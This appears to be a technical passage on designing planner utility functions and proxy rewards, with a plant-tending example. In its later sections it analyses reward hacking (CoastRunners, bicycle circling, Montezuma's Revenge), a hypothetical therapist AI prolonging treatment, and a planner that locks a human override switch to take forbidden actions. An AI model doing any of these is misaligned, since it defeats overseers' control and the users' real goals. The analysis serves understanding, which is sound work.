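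A more philosophical objection to completeness comes from *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which points out that a single reward number rules out goals whose parts can't be compared or measured on a common scale. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as possible examples. A planner still has to act every day, though, and a function that assigns a number to each plan ranks every pair of plans, including pairs the designer has no view about.

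### Tasks that no per-step function captures

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider three ways a designer might define a task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies from good to bad, or an ordering of trajectories (sequences of states and actions of a fixed length). An ordering of trajectories can express a task such as reaching a goal safely within 30 steps or, failing that, a nearer goal within 20. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward, meaning a reward that depends only on the latest step, can express.

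One of their counterexamples has two states and two actions, and the agent should take a different action in each state. A feeding schedule has the same structure. Suppose a planner can feed the plant each morning and each evening, and all it observes is the time of day. The plant needs one feed a day, at either time. Feeding twice burns the roots and never feeding starves it. Write $m_1$ and $m_0$ for the utility of feeding and not feeding in the morning, and $e_1$ and $e_0$ for the same in the evening. The two good schedules score $m_1+e_0$ and $m_0+e_1$, and the two bad ones score $m_1+e_1$ and $m_0+e_0$. Whatever numbers the designer chooses,

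$$(m_1+e_0)+(m_0+e_1)=(m_1+e_1)+(m_0+e_0).$$

If a plant should be fed exactly once a day, in the morning or the evening, two schedules are good and two are bad (feeding it twice or not at all). When the function adds a morning utility to an evening one, the good schedules can't both beat both bad ones, because the two pairs have the same total. If the designer makes the good schedules equally good and the best available, the bad ones tie with them. Discounting the evening doesn't help, since it multiplies both evening utilities by the same factor. But if the state also records whether the plant was fed in the morning, the function can reward evening feeding only when the morning feed was missed.

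A utility function can express some tasks only if acceptable policies may differ in score. Suppose starving the plant were acceptable and only double feeding were bad. A penalty of 1 per feed gives the acceptable schedules scores of 0, −1 and −1, and the bad one −2. No function could give the three acceptable schedules the same score and the bad one a lower score.

Abel and colleagues also provide algorithms that find a suitable reward function when one exists and report when none does. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm compares each one with the policies that differ from it by a single action, and solves a system of linear inequalities. In tests on small random environments, mostly with four states and three actions, nearly every setting had some inexpressible tasks. Expressible tasks became rarer as the acceptable policies grew less alike. Abel and colleagues also prove that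 a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward function expresses it in all of them, which matters to a designer who doesn't know where the planner will run.

The problem is much easier if the designer wants just one particular policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some reward function. They argue that the function should still rank all policies correctly, because programs rarely find the best one in a complex environment. This applies to planners that sample a few thousand sequences, since they rely on the function's ranking to choose among imperfect plans.

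Skalse and Abate study three classes of task: those with several objectives, those that involve attitudes to risk, and modal tasks, which concern what is possible. Their example of a modal task is the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting state, even if it never does. An ordinary reward function scores what happens rather than what could happen. For any one environment, a designer can write an equivalent reward function by listing every state from which return is possible, but no ordinary reward function works in all environments unless the modal part of the task makes no difference.

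They consider such lists contrary to the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is for an agent to cope with an unknown environment. That objection is weaker for a planner, which already has a model. The planner can search the model for a way back from each predicted state and subtract utility where it finds none. The extra searches take time, and an error in the model can lead the planner to mistake a dead end for a state with a way out.

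*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that Markov rewards and linear temporal logic, a language for conditions such as "eventually" and "always", can each express some orderings of policies that the other can't.

### Attitudes to risk

A planner that maximises an expected sum ignores risk. Skalse and Abate give the example of a choice between a certain return of 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble averages 5.5, so the planner takes it, though many people would prefer the certain 5. Economists model such people by applying a utility function $U$ to the total return, where $U$ gives each extra unit less weight than the one before.

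It is tempting to apply $U$ to each step instead and leave the rest of the planner alone. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Utility-Based Planning*, show that this usually produces wrong plans, because in general

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[U\Big(\sum_t r_t\Big)\Big]\neq \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t U(r_t)\Big].$$

The error can appear even when nothing is uncertain. Suppose the planner can fetch water in one heavy trip that takes 3 units of effort or in four light trips that take 1 each, and the designer uses $U(c)=-c^2$ for a total effort $c$. The heavy trip scores −9 and the light trips, with a total of 4, score −16, so the heavy trip is better. If the designer instead applies $U$ to each step and adds the results, the heavy trip still scores −9 but the light trips score $4\times(-1)=-4$, so the planner chooses the light trips even though they take more effort in total.

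A curved utility can also make the best action depend on how much of a resource the agent has already used. Koenig and colleagues mention a lunar rover that must reach a target within its energy limit, which corresponds to a utility of 1 within the limit and 0 beyond it. Suppose the limit is 10 units, and the rover reaches a fork where the main road uses 5 units and a shortcut uses 2 or 8 with equal probability. If the rover has already used 4 units, the main road is certain to succeed and the shortcut succeeds half the time. If it has used 7, the main road is certain to fail and the shortcut still succeeds half the time. A planner whose state includes only the rover's position can't choose correctly in both cases. Adding the energy used to the state solves the problem, but this quantity is continuous, and including it slows planning.

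Exponential utilities are the exception, because they let the planner ignore what it has already spent. With $U(c)=-2^c$, a certain cost of 3 scores −8 and an even chance of 1 or 4 scores $-(2+16)/2=-9$, so the planner prefers the certain cost even though the gamble costs less on average. If the planner has already spent 2, the scores become −32 and −36. The past spending multiplies both scores by 4, because $2^{c_1+c_2}=2^{c_1}\times 2^{c_2}$, so the planner still prefers the certain cost.

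Skalse and Abate nevertheless prove that no per-step reward reproduces an exponential utility of the original return when the discount factor is at least 0.5. In fact, they prove that if two reward functions rank all conceivable trajectories in the same way, their returns can differ only in scale and by a constant, so a per-step reward can't add any curvature. The two results are compatible because exponential utility combines steps by multiplication. Shift the example to $u(c)=1-2^c$, so that spending nothing scores 0. If the next step costs $c$ and later steps cost $C$ in total, then

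$$u(c+C)=(1-2^c)+2^c\,u(C).$$

This again has the form $r(t)+\gamma(t)u(h)$, but the "discount" $2^c$ depends on the cost of the step and exceeds 1. Skalse and Abate assume one fixed discount factor, and Bowling and colleagues' main theorem requires discount factors to be at most 1. Without that upper limit, the theorem covers all preferences that satisfy the first four conditions and in which a shared first step never changes the ranking of what follows.

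For an agent that likes risk, with $U(c)=2^{-c}$, the factors are below 1 and behave like probabilities of surviving each step. Koenig and Simmons use this to turn the problem into maximising the chance of reaching a goal, which many planners could already solve. Koenig and colleagues point out that exponential functions can't represent deadlines, and that they keep the agent's attitude to risk the same however much it has accumulated, whereas people usually become less cautious as they grow richer.

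A planner that simulates whole sequences can avoid the restriction by adding up the costs of each simulated outcome, including what it has already spent, and applying any $U$ to the total. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes a claim by researchers including Sutton that a single reward number can represent weighted objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. It can represent attitudes to risk only if the state contains enough of the past or the utility is one of the special cases.

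### Discounting and delay

In Flower, as in G2, an undiscounted planner with horizon 4 scores a prompt harvest and a postponed one equally. Breaking such ties by acting sooner fails if waiting brings any benefit. Suppose each day of delay in Flower adds 0.5 to the harvest. The planner scores tending today at 9.9 and tending on the fourth day at 11.4, so it waits. The next day it makes the same comparison over a new four-day horizon and waits again.

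Lattimore and Hutter (2011) analyse a similar case in *Time Consistent Discounting*. An agent can collect a reward once, and the reward rises from 1/2 at the first step to 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. An undiscounted agent with a horizon of 2 always sees a larger reward one step ahead, so it never collects anything. With $\gamma=0.9$, collecting at the first, second, third or fourth step is worth 0.500, 0.600, 0.608 or 0.583 from the start, so the agent plans to collect at the third step. It still prefers to do so when it gets there.

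Lattimore and Hutter call a discounting scheme time-consistent if an agent that uses it never abandons an earlier plan merely because time has passed. Many people are not time-consistent. They prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, but 30 days later would rather have \$100 today than \$110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward after $\tau$ days by $1+\kappa\tau$, reproduces this reversal. With $\kappa=0.2$, the \$110 is initially worth 15.3 and the \$100 is worth 14.3, but 30 days later they are worth 91.7 and 100. Under the usual discount $\gamma^\tau$, moving both dates closer by the same amount multiplies both values by the same factor, so their order never changes.

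Their main theorem covers discounts that may change as the agent ages. Let $d^k_t$ be the weight the agent gives at time $k$ to a reward at time $t$. The scheme is time-consistent exactly when the weights at time $k$ are a multiple of the original ones, $d^k_t=\alpha_k d^1_t$ for all $t\ge k$. If the weights depend only on the delay $\tau$, only the geometric form $\gamma^\tau$ is consistent. A fixed end date, after which rewards have no weight, is also consistent, because its weights depend on the date. A horizon that moves forward with the agent, as in the planner with horizon 4, is inconsistent.

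The inconsistency is often harmless. Lattimore and Hutter observe that programs for games like chess search to a fixed depth and rarely seem to procrastinate, presumably because few games reward delay in this way. They also show that cutting off a consistent discount at a sufficiently distant horizon loses little utility. In the rising-reward example, even an agent with horizon 2 collects at the third step when $\gamma=0.9$.

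An agent that knows it is inconsistent could predict its own later choices and plan around them, as a player in a game plans around opponents. In the undiscounted example with horizon 2, this produces two stable arrangements, in which the agent would collect either at every odd step or at every even step. They give different rewards, and the theory has no general rule for choosing between them. Lattimore and Hutter count this as another reason to use consistent discounts.

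Consistency doesn't make a discount factor right. According to *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019), Paul Samuelson, who introduced the standard form in 1937, stressed that its assumptions were arbitrary, and economists adopted it because it was easy to work with. One justification for the factor is that the agent has a probability of $1-\gamma$ of dying at each step. Without such a risk, the factor just makes later events matter less. At $\gamma=0.9$ per day, a loss of 1,000 in fifty days counts as about 5, so a planner with a long enough horizon would accept that loss in exchange for one harvest today. At $\gamma=0.99$, the same loss counts as about 605.

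A discount can also depend on the agent's age, so that the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) describes a time-consistent discount of this kind as an effective choice. The agent can instead maximise the long-run average utility per step without discounting, but that average isn't affected by anything that happens only a finite number of times. For example, a single fire that burns down the kitchen and subtracts 1,000 from the total utility doesn't change the average, provided the tomatoes keep coming afterwards.

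### How far ahead to look

A horizon of 3 kept the planner from ever tending a plant in G1, and a discount factor $\gamma$ can have the same effect. From G1, tending is worthwhile only if the discounted value of the harvest exceeds the discounted penalty for four days' work, so when $\gamma$ is below about 0.235, the planner waits however long its horizon is. As a rough guide, the first $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps carry most of the weight, which is 10 steps at $\gamma=0.9$ and 100 at $\gamma=0.99$.

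With a perfect model and unlimited computing time, a designer would match the planner's horizon and discount to the true objective. Jiang, Kulesza, Singh and Lewis showed in 2015 that a planner with an inaccurate model may do better by planning less far ahead, even when the designer judges the results over the long run. When they estimated the model from little data, the best discount factor for planning was lower than the one used to judge the results, and it rose as the data increased.

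Errors in the model affect a long plan more than a short one. Suppose the planner can either cut cress today for a guaranteed utility of 3 or start a four-day project that yields 10 only if every day goes well. The model puts the chance of a good day at 0.9, but the true chance is 0.7. The project's expected utility is $10\times 0.9^4=6.6$ according to the model, but its true expected utility is $10\times 0.7^4=2.4$. A planner that looks four days ahead chooses the project, while one that looks only one day ahead cuts the cress and does better on average.

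Jiang and colleagues also point to the number of policies that the planner might choose. With a low discount factor, few policies can ever come out best. A higher factor lets in more of them, which makes it more likely that one looks best only because of an error in the estimates. Statisticians call this problem overfitting, as when a flexible formula fits the accidents of a small sample. A shorter horizon reduces this risk but leaves out more of what the designer cares about. The designer can choose between horizons by testing the planner with each one, either in the real environment or on data not used to build the model.

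### Weights, exchange rates and constraints

Most practical functions add several terms for each step. Koenig and colleagues describe the usual form as a weighted sum, $\sum_j w_j\,u_j$, and note that choosing the weights is one of the hardest parts of using these methods to support human decisions. The weights determine how much of one thing the planner will trade for another. In the plant example, a harvest adds 10 and a day's tending subtracts 0.1, so the planner will tend for up to 100 days to get one harvest. If the designer also subtracts 0.5 for each litre of water, a harvest is worth 20 litres and a litre is worth five days' tending, even if the designer never considered that last comparison.

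A weighted sum can't express every compromise. Suppose the planner has enough water to grow 10 units of tomatoes, 10 units of beans, or 4 units of each, and the household wants some of both. If the weights on tomatoes and beans are $w$ and $1-w$, the better of the single-crop plans scores at least 5 and the mixed plan always scores 4. No weights select the mixed plan, but a rule that maximises the smaller harvest does. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if a per-step reward can reproduce a way of ranking policies by several objectives, some weighted sum of those objectives can too. So, except in degenerate cases, no per-step reward can reproduce a rule that maximises the lowest-scoring objective, puts objectives in strict order of priority, or maximises one objective while keeping another above a threshold.

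Keeping the terms separate gives the designer more freedom. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several reward terms, each with its own requirement, can pick out any set of deterministic policies, including the two good feeding schedules. A planner that simulates whole sequences can easily keep a separate total for each term and apply any rule to the totals.

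Designers often want to set a limit rather than an exchange rate. Suppose the household allows an average of 10 litres of water a day. Plan A yields 5 and uses 10 litres, plan B yields 10 and uses 11, and plan C yields nothing and uses 7. A is better than B, because B breaks the limit. But if a coin toss decides between A and C, the average yield is 2.5 and the average use is 8.5 litres. If it decides between B and C, the averages are 5 and 9 litres. Both tosses stay within the limit, so the one with B is better. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained problems fall outside their theorem. Ranking plans first by the probability of breaking a limit and only then by yield preserves independence but violates continuity.

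The usual substitute is a penalty, but the right size depends on the environment. Xie, Gao and Zhu (2020), in *Generalized Inverse Planning*, repeat an example by Michael Littman and colleagues in which an agent should reach a goal without entering a bad state. The reward for reaching the goal is 1 and the discount factor is 0.8. When the environment's slip probability is 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 produces the right behavior. When it is 0.3, the penalty has to exceed 0.48. A utility function tuned in the first environment could therefore make the planner misbehave in the second.

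Making the penalty enormous causes a different problem. With a penalty of 1,000 for flooding the kitchen, the planner accepts up to a 0.96% chance of flooding for a harvest worth 9.6. With a penalty of a million, a one in 100,000 chance of flooding outweighs the harvest, so the planner leaves the plant dry. An infinite penalty would make the smallest predicted difference in flood risk override everything else, even if that difference were only an error in the model.

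A hard constraint with a threshold avoids both extremes. The planner first discards every plan with a predicted chance of flooding above, say, one in 1,000, and then maximises utility among the rest. The designer also has to specify what happens if no plan passes. A planner that replans daily can take this risk again each day, and if it takes the full one in 1,000 every time, the chance of a flood within a year is about 31%. To enforce an annual limit, the program has to record how much risk it has already taken that year.

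### Scoring whole histories

Limits of this kind concern the whole course of events. A utility function can score only the end state, as the camera-based planner does when it compares its final prediction with a goal picture, or it can score the entire history. In his 2021 essay *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes gives the example of an agent that scores plans partly by whether humans remain in control throughout. He contrasts this with preferences about future states alone, which tend to give an agent reasons to stop people from interfering.

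In the earlier example of a planner that can buy fruiting plants, the keeper might forbid the purchases, but the planner might be able to lock the keeper's override switch without losing any utility. Over four days, locking the switch and buying the plants yields 16, while leaving the switch alone and tending yields 9.6. If the utility function adds 10 when the keeper has control at the end of the fourth day, the planner locks the switch, buys the plants and unlocks the switch before that day ends, for a total of 26 instead of 19.6. If the function adds the 10 only when the keeper has control on all four days, locking the switch yields 16 and leaving it alone yields 19.6, so the planner leaves it alone.

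A bonus below 6.4 wouldn't prevent the lockout. The bonus is also all-or-nothing, so if a fault locks the switch on the first day, the planner has lost the bonus and gains nothing by unlocking the switch. A separate bonus for each day of control would give the planner a reason to unlock it, but would also let the planner give up a day of control whenever the gain exceeded that day's bonus. Byrnes's version relies on a learned concept of humans being in control, which a search through many plans can exploit just as it can exploit a detector of thoughts. He also thinks a useful agent needs some preferences about future states, so the two kinds of preference have to coexist.

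Utilities over histories can describe any behavior at all, as Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, pointed out in his 2018 essay *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. For any deterministic policy $\pi$, define

$$u_\pi(h)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one } \pi \text{ would take}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An agent that follows $\pi$ maximises this function. The planner that waits forever in G1 and a robot that only twitches each maximise a function of this kind. We therefore can't predict what an agent will do just from knowing that it maximises some utility over histories, and in particular we can't conclude that it will seek power or resist correction. Such a function is also of little help to the designer, because writing $u_\pi$ requires knowing the right action in every situation, and a designer who knew that wouldn't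 need a planner.

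## Rewarding outcomes rather than the signs that precede them

Designers rarely know the right action in every situation, but they usually know what result they want and some of what tends to come before it. In the plant example, the result is fruit, and flowers come before it. A designer can include a term for either in the utility function. An outcome measure records whether the wanted result has happened, such as the 10 for arriving at Fruit. A predictive proxy records something that usually comes before the result, such as a bonus for flowers.

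Proxies are attractive because outcomes are often rare, late or hard to sense. A planner that looks three days ahead from G1 finds flowers in its plans but never a harvest. A camera can pick out a yellow flower more easily than a green tomato behind a leaf, and it can't detect how a tomato tastes. Proxies can also help agents that learn by trial and error. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) points out that designers often reward means as well as ends because frequent rewards can teach useful behavior faster than a rare final one. Biologists explain some human desires in a similar way. The desires for food and play seem to be hardwired, although they are only indirectly related to genetic fitness.

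### A bonus for flowers

Suppose the designer adds a bonus $w$ for each day that ends with the plant in Flower and leaves the rest of the function alone. The full five-day cycle includes one such day, so it now earns $9.6 + w$. A plant left in Flower earns $w$ every day. In the long run, leaving it there scores higher when

$$w > \frac{9.6+w}{5}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad w > 2.4.$$

At $w=3$, for example, the cycle earns 2.52 a day, while keeping the plant permanently in flower earns 3. A planner with a perfect model and a very long horizon therefore brings the plant into flower and stops tending it, and the household gets no tomatoes.

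The threshold depends on how often the planner can harvest. Suppose the plant needs 92 days of rest after each picking, during which the planner can do nothing useful. The cycle then lasts 97 days and still earns $9.6+w$, so the threshold falls to $9.6/96 = 0.1$. Any bonus larger than the penalty for one day of tending would make the planner stop harvesting permanently.

For a planner with a short horizon, no bonus is safe, even with the original plant. If $w = 0.01$ and the plant has just come into flower, an undiscounted planner with horizon 4 scores 9.90 for harvesting today and 9.93 for harvesting on the fourth day. It therefore puts off the harvest every day, as it did when waiting made the harvest larger. This is poor behavior even by the function it maximises, because it earns 0.01 a day when the full cycle would earn about 1.92.

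The same thing happens for any positive $w$ at every horizon from 2 to 5. None of these horizons is long enough for a second harvest, so harvesting today gains the planner almost nothing later, while each day of delay adds $w$. At horizon 5, harvesting today leaves time to bring the plant back into flower on the last day, but that adds only $w - 0.3$, while delaying adds $4w$. At horizon 6, a second harvest fits into the plan, and the threshold is 2.4 again.

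Discounting penalizes delay. At horizon 4, postponing the harvest by a day loses $9.9(1-\gamma)$, so the planner harvests promptly if $w$ is below 0.099 at $\gamma=0.99$, or below 0.99 at $\gamma=0.9$. With an unlimited horizon, these discount factors raise the threshold only from 2.4 to 2.44 and 2.81, respectively.

A designer could easily miss the problem in a short test. The planner with horizon 3, which never tended a plant in G1, can reach Flower in three days, so any bonus above 0.3 makes tending worthwhile. The plant grows for three days, and the bonus appears to have fixed the planner. On the fourth day the planner compares 9.9 for harvesting now with $9.9+2w$ for harvesting two days later, and it waits from then on.

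### Confusing reward with value

In the plant example, Flower's high value came entirely from the harvest that would follow. Adding a bonus for Flower to the utility function lets the planner collect some of that value without harvesting. Marklund and colleagues call this conflating reward and value, and define it exactly.

Let $r(s)$ be the true reward for being in state $s$, and let $r_*$ be the highest average reward per step that any policy can achieve in the long run. The value $V_*(s)$ is the expected total, starting from $s$ and acting optimally, of the amounts by which the rewards exceed $r_*$. A written reward $\hat r$ conflates the two if there are numbers $c>0$ and $k$ such that

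$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,V_*$$

for some $\beta$ above 0 and at most 1. The numbers $c$ and $k$ allow for a change of scale and a constant shift, neither of which affects how the function ranks policies. The number $\beta$ is the degree of conflation. At $\beta=1$ the designer has simply entered the values as rewards.

The main example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". The common state has a reward of 0, and moving out of it succeeds only with a small probability $\epsilon$, so the agent usually spends a long time there. When a move succeeds, the agent reaches the instrumental goal, which has a reward of −1. Moving again takes it to the terminal goal, which has a large reward $M$, and from there it always returns to the common state. The agent can stay in the common state or at the instrumental goal indefinitely. The plant with the long rest has a similar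 structure, with Flower as the instrumental goal and Fruit as the terminal goal.

The best policy is to keep moving, which earns an average of

$$r_* = \frac{\epsilon(M-1)}{1+2\epsilon}.$$

With $\epsilon=1/15$ and $M=20$, this is about 1.12 per step. The worst policy goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, for an average of −1.

Suppose the designer gives the instrumental goal a bonus $b$ in place of the −1. Staying there earns $b$ per step, and always moving earns $\epsilon(b+M)/(1+2\epsilon)$, so staying is better when $b > \epsilon M/(1+\epsilon)$. If $\epsilon$ is 1/100, a bonus of $M/100$ is enough. Marklund and colleagues use a bonus of $M/20$, which is enough when $\epsilon$ is below 1/19.

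Their Theorem 1 assumes that the written reward always has a degree of conflation of at least some positive number $\beta_*$. If $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough, every policy that maximises the written reward then earns a true average of −1, the worst possible. The proof in the extended version, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), uses $\epsilon < \beta_*/3$ and $M > 9/\beta_*^2$. For $\beta_* = 0.1$, that means $\epsilon < 1/30$ and $M > 900$.

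The limits in the proof are sufficient but not necessary, and the exact threshold is easy to calculate for given values of $\epsilon$ and $M$. With $\epsilon=1/15$ and $M=20$, the best policy switches to the worst one when $\beta$ passes about 0.13. With $\epsilon=1/100$ and $M=1{,}000$, it switches at about 0.011, so a function that is almost 99% true reward can still produce the worst behavior.

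A small error in the function has such a large effect because the best policy changes abruptly. Marklund and colleagues explain this with a diagram that plots each policy as a point in a triangle, with one corner for each of the three states. A point's position shows the share of time the policy spends in each state. The terminal goal is the top corner. No policy can spend more than $\epsilon/(1+2\epsilon)$ of its time there, or one step in 17 when $\epsilon=1/15$, so the achievable points form a thin sliver along the bottom edge. The sliver's three corners are always staying in the common state, always staying at the instrumental goal, and always moving, which lies slightly above the line between the other two.

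A reward function corresponds to a direction in this diagram, and the best policy is the corner that lies farthest in that direction. When $M$ is large, the true reward points almost straight up, and the best policy is the corner for always moving. But the sliver is so flat that if the written reward tilts slightly toward the instrumental goal, the farthest corner becomes the one for staying at that goal, and the agent spends all its time in a different state.

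Marklund and colleagues identify two properties of an environment that make it sensitive to conflation:

- Some states have high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Some states have high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

In the plant example, the planner can reach Fruit at most one day in five, but it can keep the plant in Flower indefinitely. Staying in Flower yields a true utility of 0 a day, compared with an average of 1.92 for the full cycle. How much conflation it takes to stop the planner from harvesting still depends on the numbers. Suppose the designer gives weight $1-\beta$ to the true utility of each step and weight $\beta$ to the value of the state it leads to. An undiscounted planner with an unlimited horizon keeps harvesting until $\beta$ reaches about 0.49. With the 92 days of rest, the limit is about 0.02.

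Marklund and colleagues note that Theorem 1 applies only to the three-state example, and they leave a more general theorem to future work. They also expect their definition to be too restrictive for real settings, where a written reward is unlikely to be an exact blend of reward and value. The two properties are therefore a reason to examine a proxy closely, but they don't prove it will fail.

The paper's evidence outside the three-state example is more informal. In the computer game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder to get a key and complete the level, which ends the game. An agent trained by other researchers reached the top rung and stayed there, because its reward function rewarded it for being on the way to the key. That function was learned from human judgments, and Marklund and colleagues prove that a common method of learning rewards can cause conflation.

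Their other two cases are hypothetical. In the first, an AI therapist treats people who compulsively wash their hands, and it earns reward whenever a patient resists the urge for a minute. A cured patient would stop coming, so the therapist earns more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise than by moving on to longer ones. The second case reverses the familiar worry that an AI system will avoid shutdown to achieve some other goal. The designers want the agent to shut itself down and reward each step toward doing so, which gives it a reason to stay on and keep taking such steps.

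### Chess, a bicycle and a boat

In the section *3.2 Goals and Rewards* of their textbook, Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward a chess program for winning and not for subgoals such as taking pieces, because the program might otherwise find a way to achieve the subgoals "without achieving the real goal". For example, a planner that scores each capture would get a higher total by taking a few undefended pieces before playing an available checkmate. Chess programs do often count pieces, but they do it to estimate the value of positions where the search stops, not after every capture.

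Chess also makes the advice unusually easy to follow. The lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) give it as an example of a very limited domain where we know exactly how to write the player's utility function: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. The player wants to protect the queen only because doing so helps to win. A household's goals are much harder to list, so it is harder to tell which of them are only means to other goals.

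In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that headed toward the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

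Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) illustrate the problem with a line of four positions leading to a goal. The step into the goal gives a reward of 100, and every other step, forward or backward, gives −1. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 to the reward for each forward step before the last. A forward step now gives 2 and a backward step still gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it steps forward and back.

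An undiscounted planner one step from the goal earns 100 by entering it, but earns 101 by stepping back ($-1$), returning ($+2$) and then entering ($+100$). Any planner that looks at least three steps ahead therefore backs away, and does so again each time it returns to that position. A longer horizon helped with a small flower bonus because the plant's second harvest gave the planner a reason not to delay the first. It doesn't help here because nothing follows the goal.

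OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20% more on average than human players.

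OpenAI's researchers used the game's own score to reward the boat because they assumed that it would reflect finishing the race. DeepMind (2020) presents this as a case of shaping, which means adding rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn, but the researchers hadn't added the points for targets. Changing the size of a bonus couldn't have fixed the function, because it had no term for finishing, the outcome that mattered to them. They would have had to add one.

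Both agents learned by trial and error rather than by planning, but a planner with either function would have the same reason to circle, since circling earns more. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traces well-known failures of this kind to bonuses that lack a particular mathematical form. Adding a bonus with that form doesn't change which policy is best.

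### Which kind of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. People now call this Goodhart's law and apply it to any measure that stops working once it becomes a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways this can happen. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarise their scheme, and the table applies it to plants.

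| Type | How the measure fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure is only imperfectly related to the outcome, so a very high score is partly luck | The planner picks the pot with the most buds, which yields less than the buds suggested |
| Extremal | The relation holds in the usual range and breaks down outside it | Plants with more flowers give more fruit, until fertiliser produces more flowers than the plant can feed |
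| Causal | The measure and the outcome occur together, but changing one doesn't change the other | Good soil produces both dark leaves and fruit, and the planner dyes the leaves |
| Adversarial | Somebody manipulates the measure | A shop finds out that the planner pays for flowers and sells it plants that never fruit |

*Embedded Agency* describes the regressional type as seemingly the easiest to overcome, because a designer can correct for luck with Bayes' rule. Suppose differences in bud count are half due to real differences in yield and half due to chance. If a pot's buds predict 6 tomatoes more than average, the designer should then expect about 3 more. If the same correction applies to every pot, the pot with the most buds is still the best choice, and the household is only disappointed if it expected the full 6. The extremal type is harder to anticipate, because the measure works well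 until the planner pushes it beyond anything the designer has seen.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates the causal type with the length of answers to questions. Longer answers may tend to be better because being informative makes an answer both longer and better. Choosing answers for their length then gives longer answers without making them better.

The flower bonus belongs mainly to the causal type, although flowers, unlike dark leaves, are a step toward fruit. Moving a plant from G3 into Flower brings the harvest closer, but the planner gets the same bonus for keeping it there another day, which doesn't. In every garden the designer has seen, fruit followed flowers because people kept tending the plants. The planner controls the tending, so it can get flowers without fruit. The problem is also partly extremal, since the designer has probably never seen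 a plant stay in flower for 200 days.

To discover the problem, the designer would need to see what happens when somebody stops tending a flowering plant. More records of well-tended gardens wouldn't reveal it, because flowers precede fruit in all of them. A better world model wouldn't help either. The planner's model already predicts correctly that an untended plant stays in Flower, and the planner uses this prediction to choose its plan.

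The planner with the flower bonus doesn't interfere with any measurement. The plant really is in flower, and the function adds exactly what the designer wrote. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses the word "adversarial" for a learned policy that actively manipulates its own proxy, which describes the photograph in front of the camera better than it describes the flower bonus.

### When a proxy does no harm

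Many utility functions contain proxies and cause no trouble. In its account of the boat, OpenAI writes of imperfect but easily measured proxies, "Often this works well". Marklund and colleagues consider a similar defence of rewarding means: people assign value to the states that lead to success, so an agent rewarded for being in those states should complete the task much as a person would. They reject this as a general claim, but it is true in some environments, and the plant example shows the conditions it requires.

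Rewarding a proxy is safe when the planner can't hold it or repeat it easily. Suppose an untended flower drops off within a day and the plant returns to G1. The planner can no longer collect the bonus by waiting, but it can still skip the harvest and grow a new flower, which earns $w-0.3$ every four days. In the long run, this beats the full cycle only if $w$ exceeds 39.9. The planner with horizon 4 switches at a lower value of $w$, 10.2, but that is still more than the harvest is worth.

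Giving the bonus only on the day the plant enters Flower has a similar effect on the original plant, because the planner no longer gains anything by waiting there. But this depends on what else the planner can do. Suppose it gains a "prune" action, which subtracts 0.1, removes the flowers and returns the plant to G3. It can then prune and tend on alternate days and collect $w-0.2$ every two days. With a long horizon, this becomes the better plan at a bonus of about 6.7. With horizon 4, the planner starts pruning at any bonus above 0.2, because its plan always includes a later harvest. Adding an action can therefore make a previously harmless proxy harmful, even if the utility function stays the same.

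A proxy is also safe if the outcome always follows it. If a plant in Flower always turned to Fruit the next day, every flower would lead to a harvest and the bonus would add $w$ to each cycle. The bonus could still distort comparisons with other terms. For example, with water at 0.5 per litre, a flower bonus of 5 would raise the most water the planner would use for a harvest from 20 litres to 30.

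Even a proxy that conflicts with the outcome does limited damage if its total is small. A chess planner that adds 0.01 per capture can collect at most 0.15 in a game, because it can take at most 15 of the opponent's pieces. A win is worth 2 more than a loss, so, ignoring draws, the planner would give up at most 7.5 percentage points of its chance of winning to make captures. The flower bonus has no such cap, because every extra day in Flower adds another $w$.

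El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that over-optimising a measure can be either useless or harmful, depending on the probability of very large gaps between the measure and the goal.

### A test for each term

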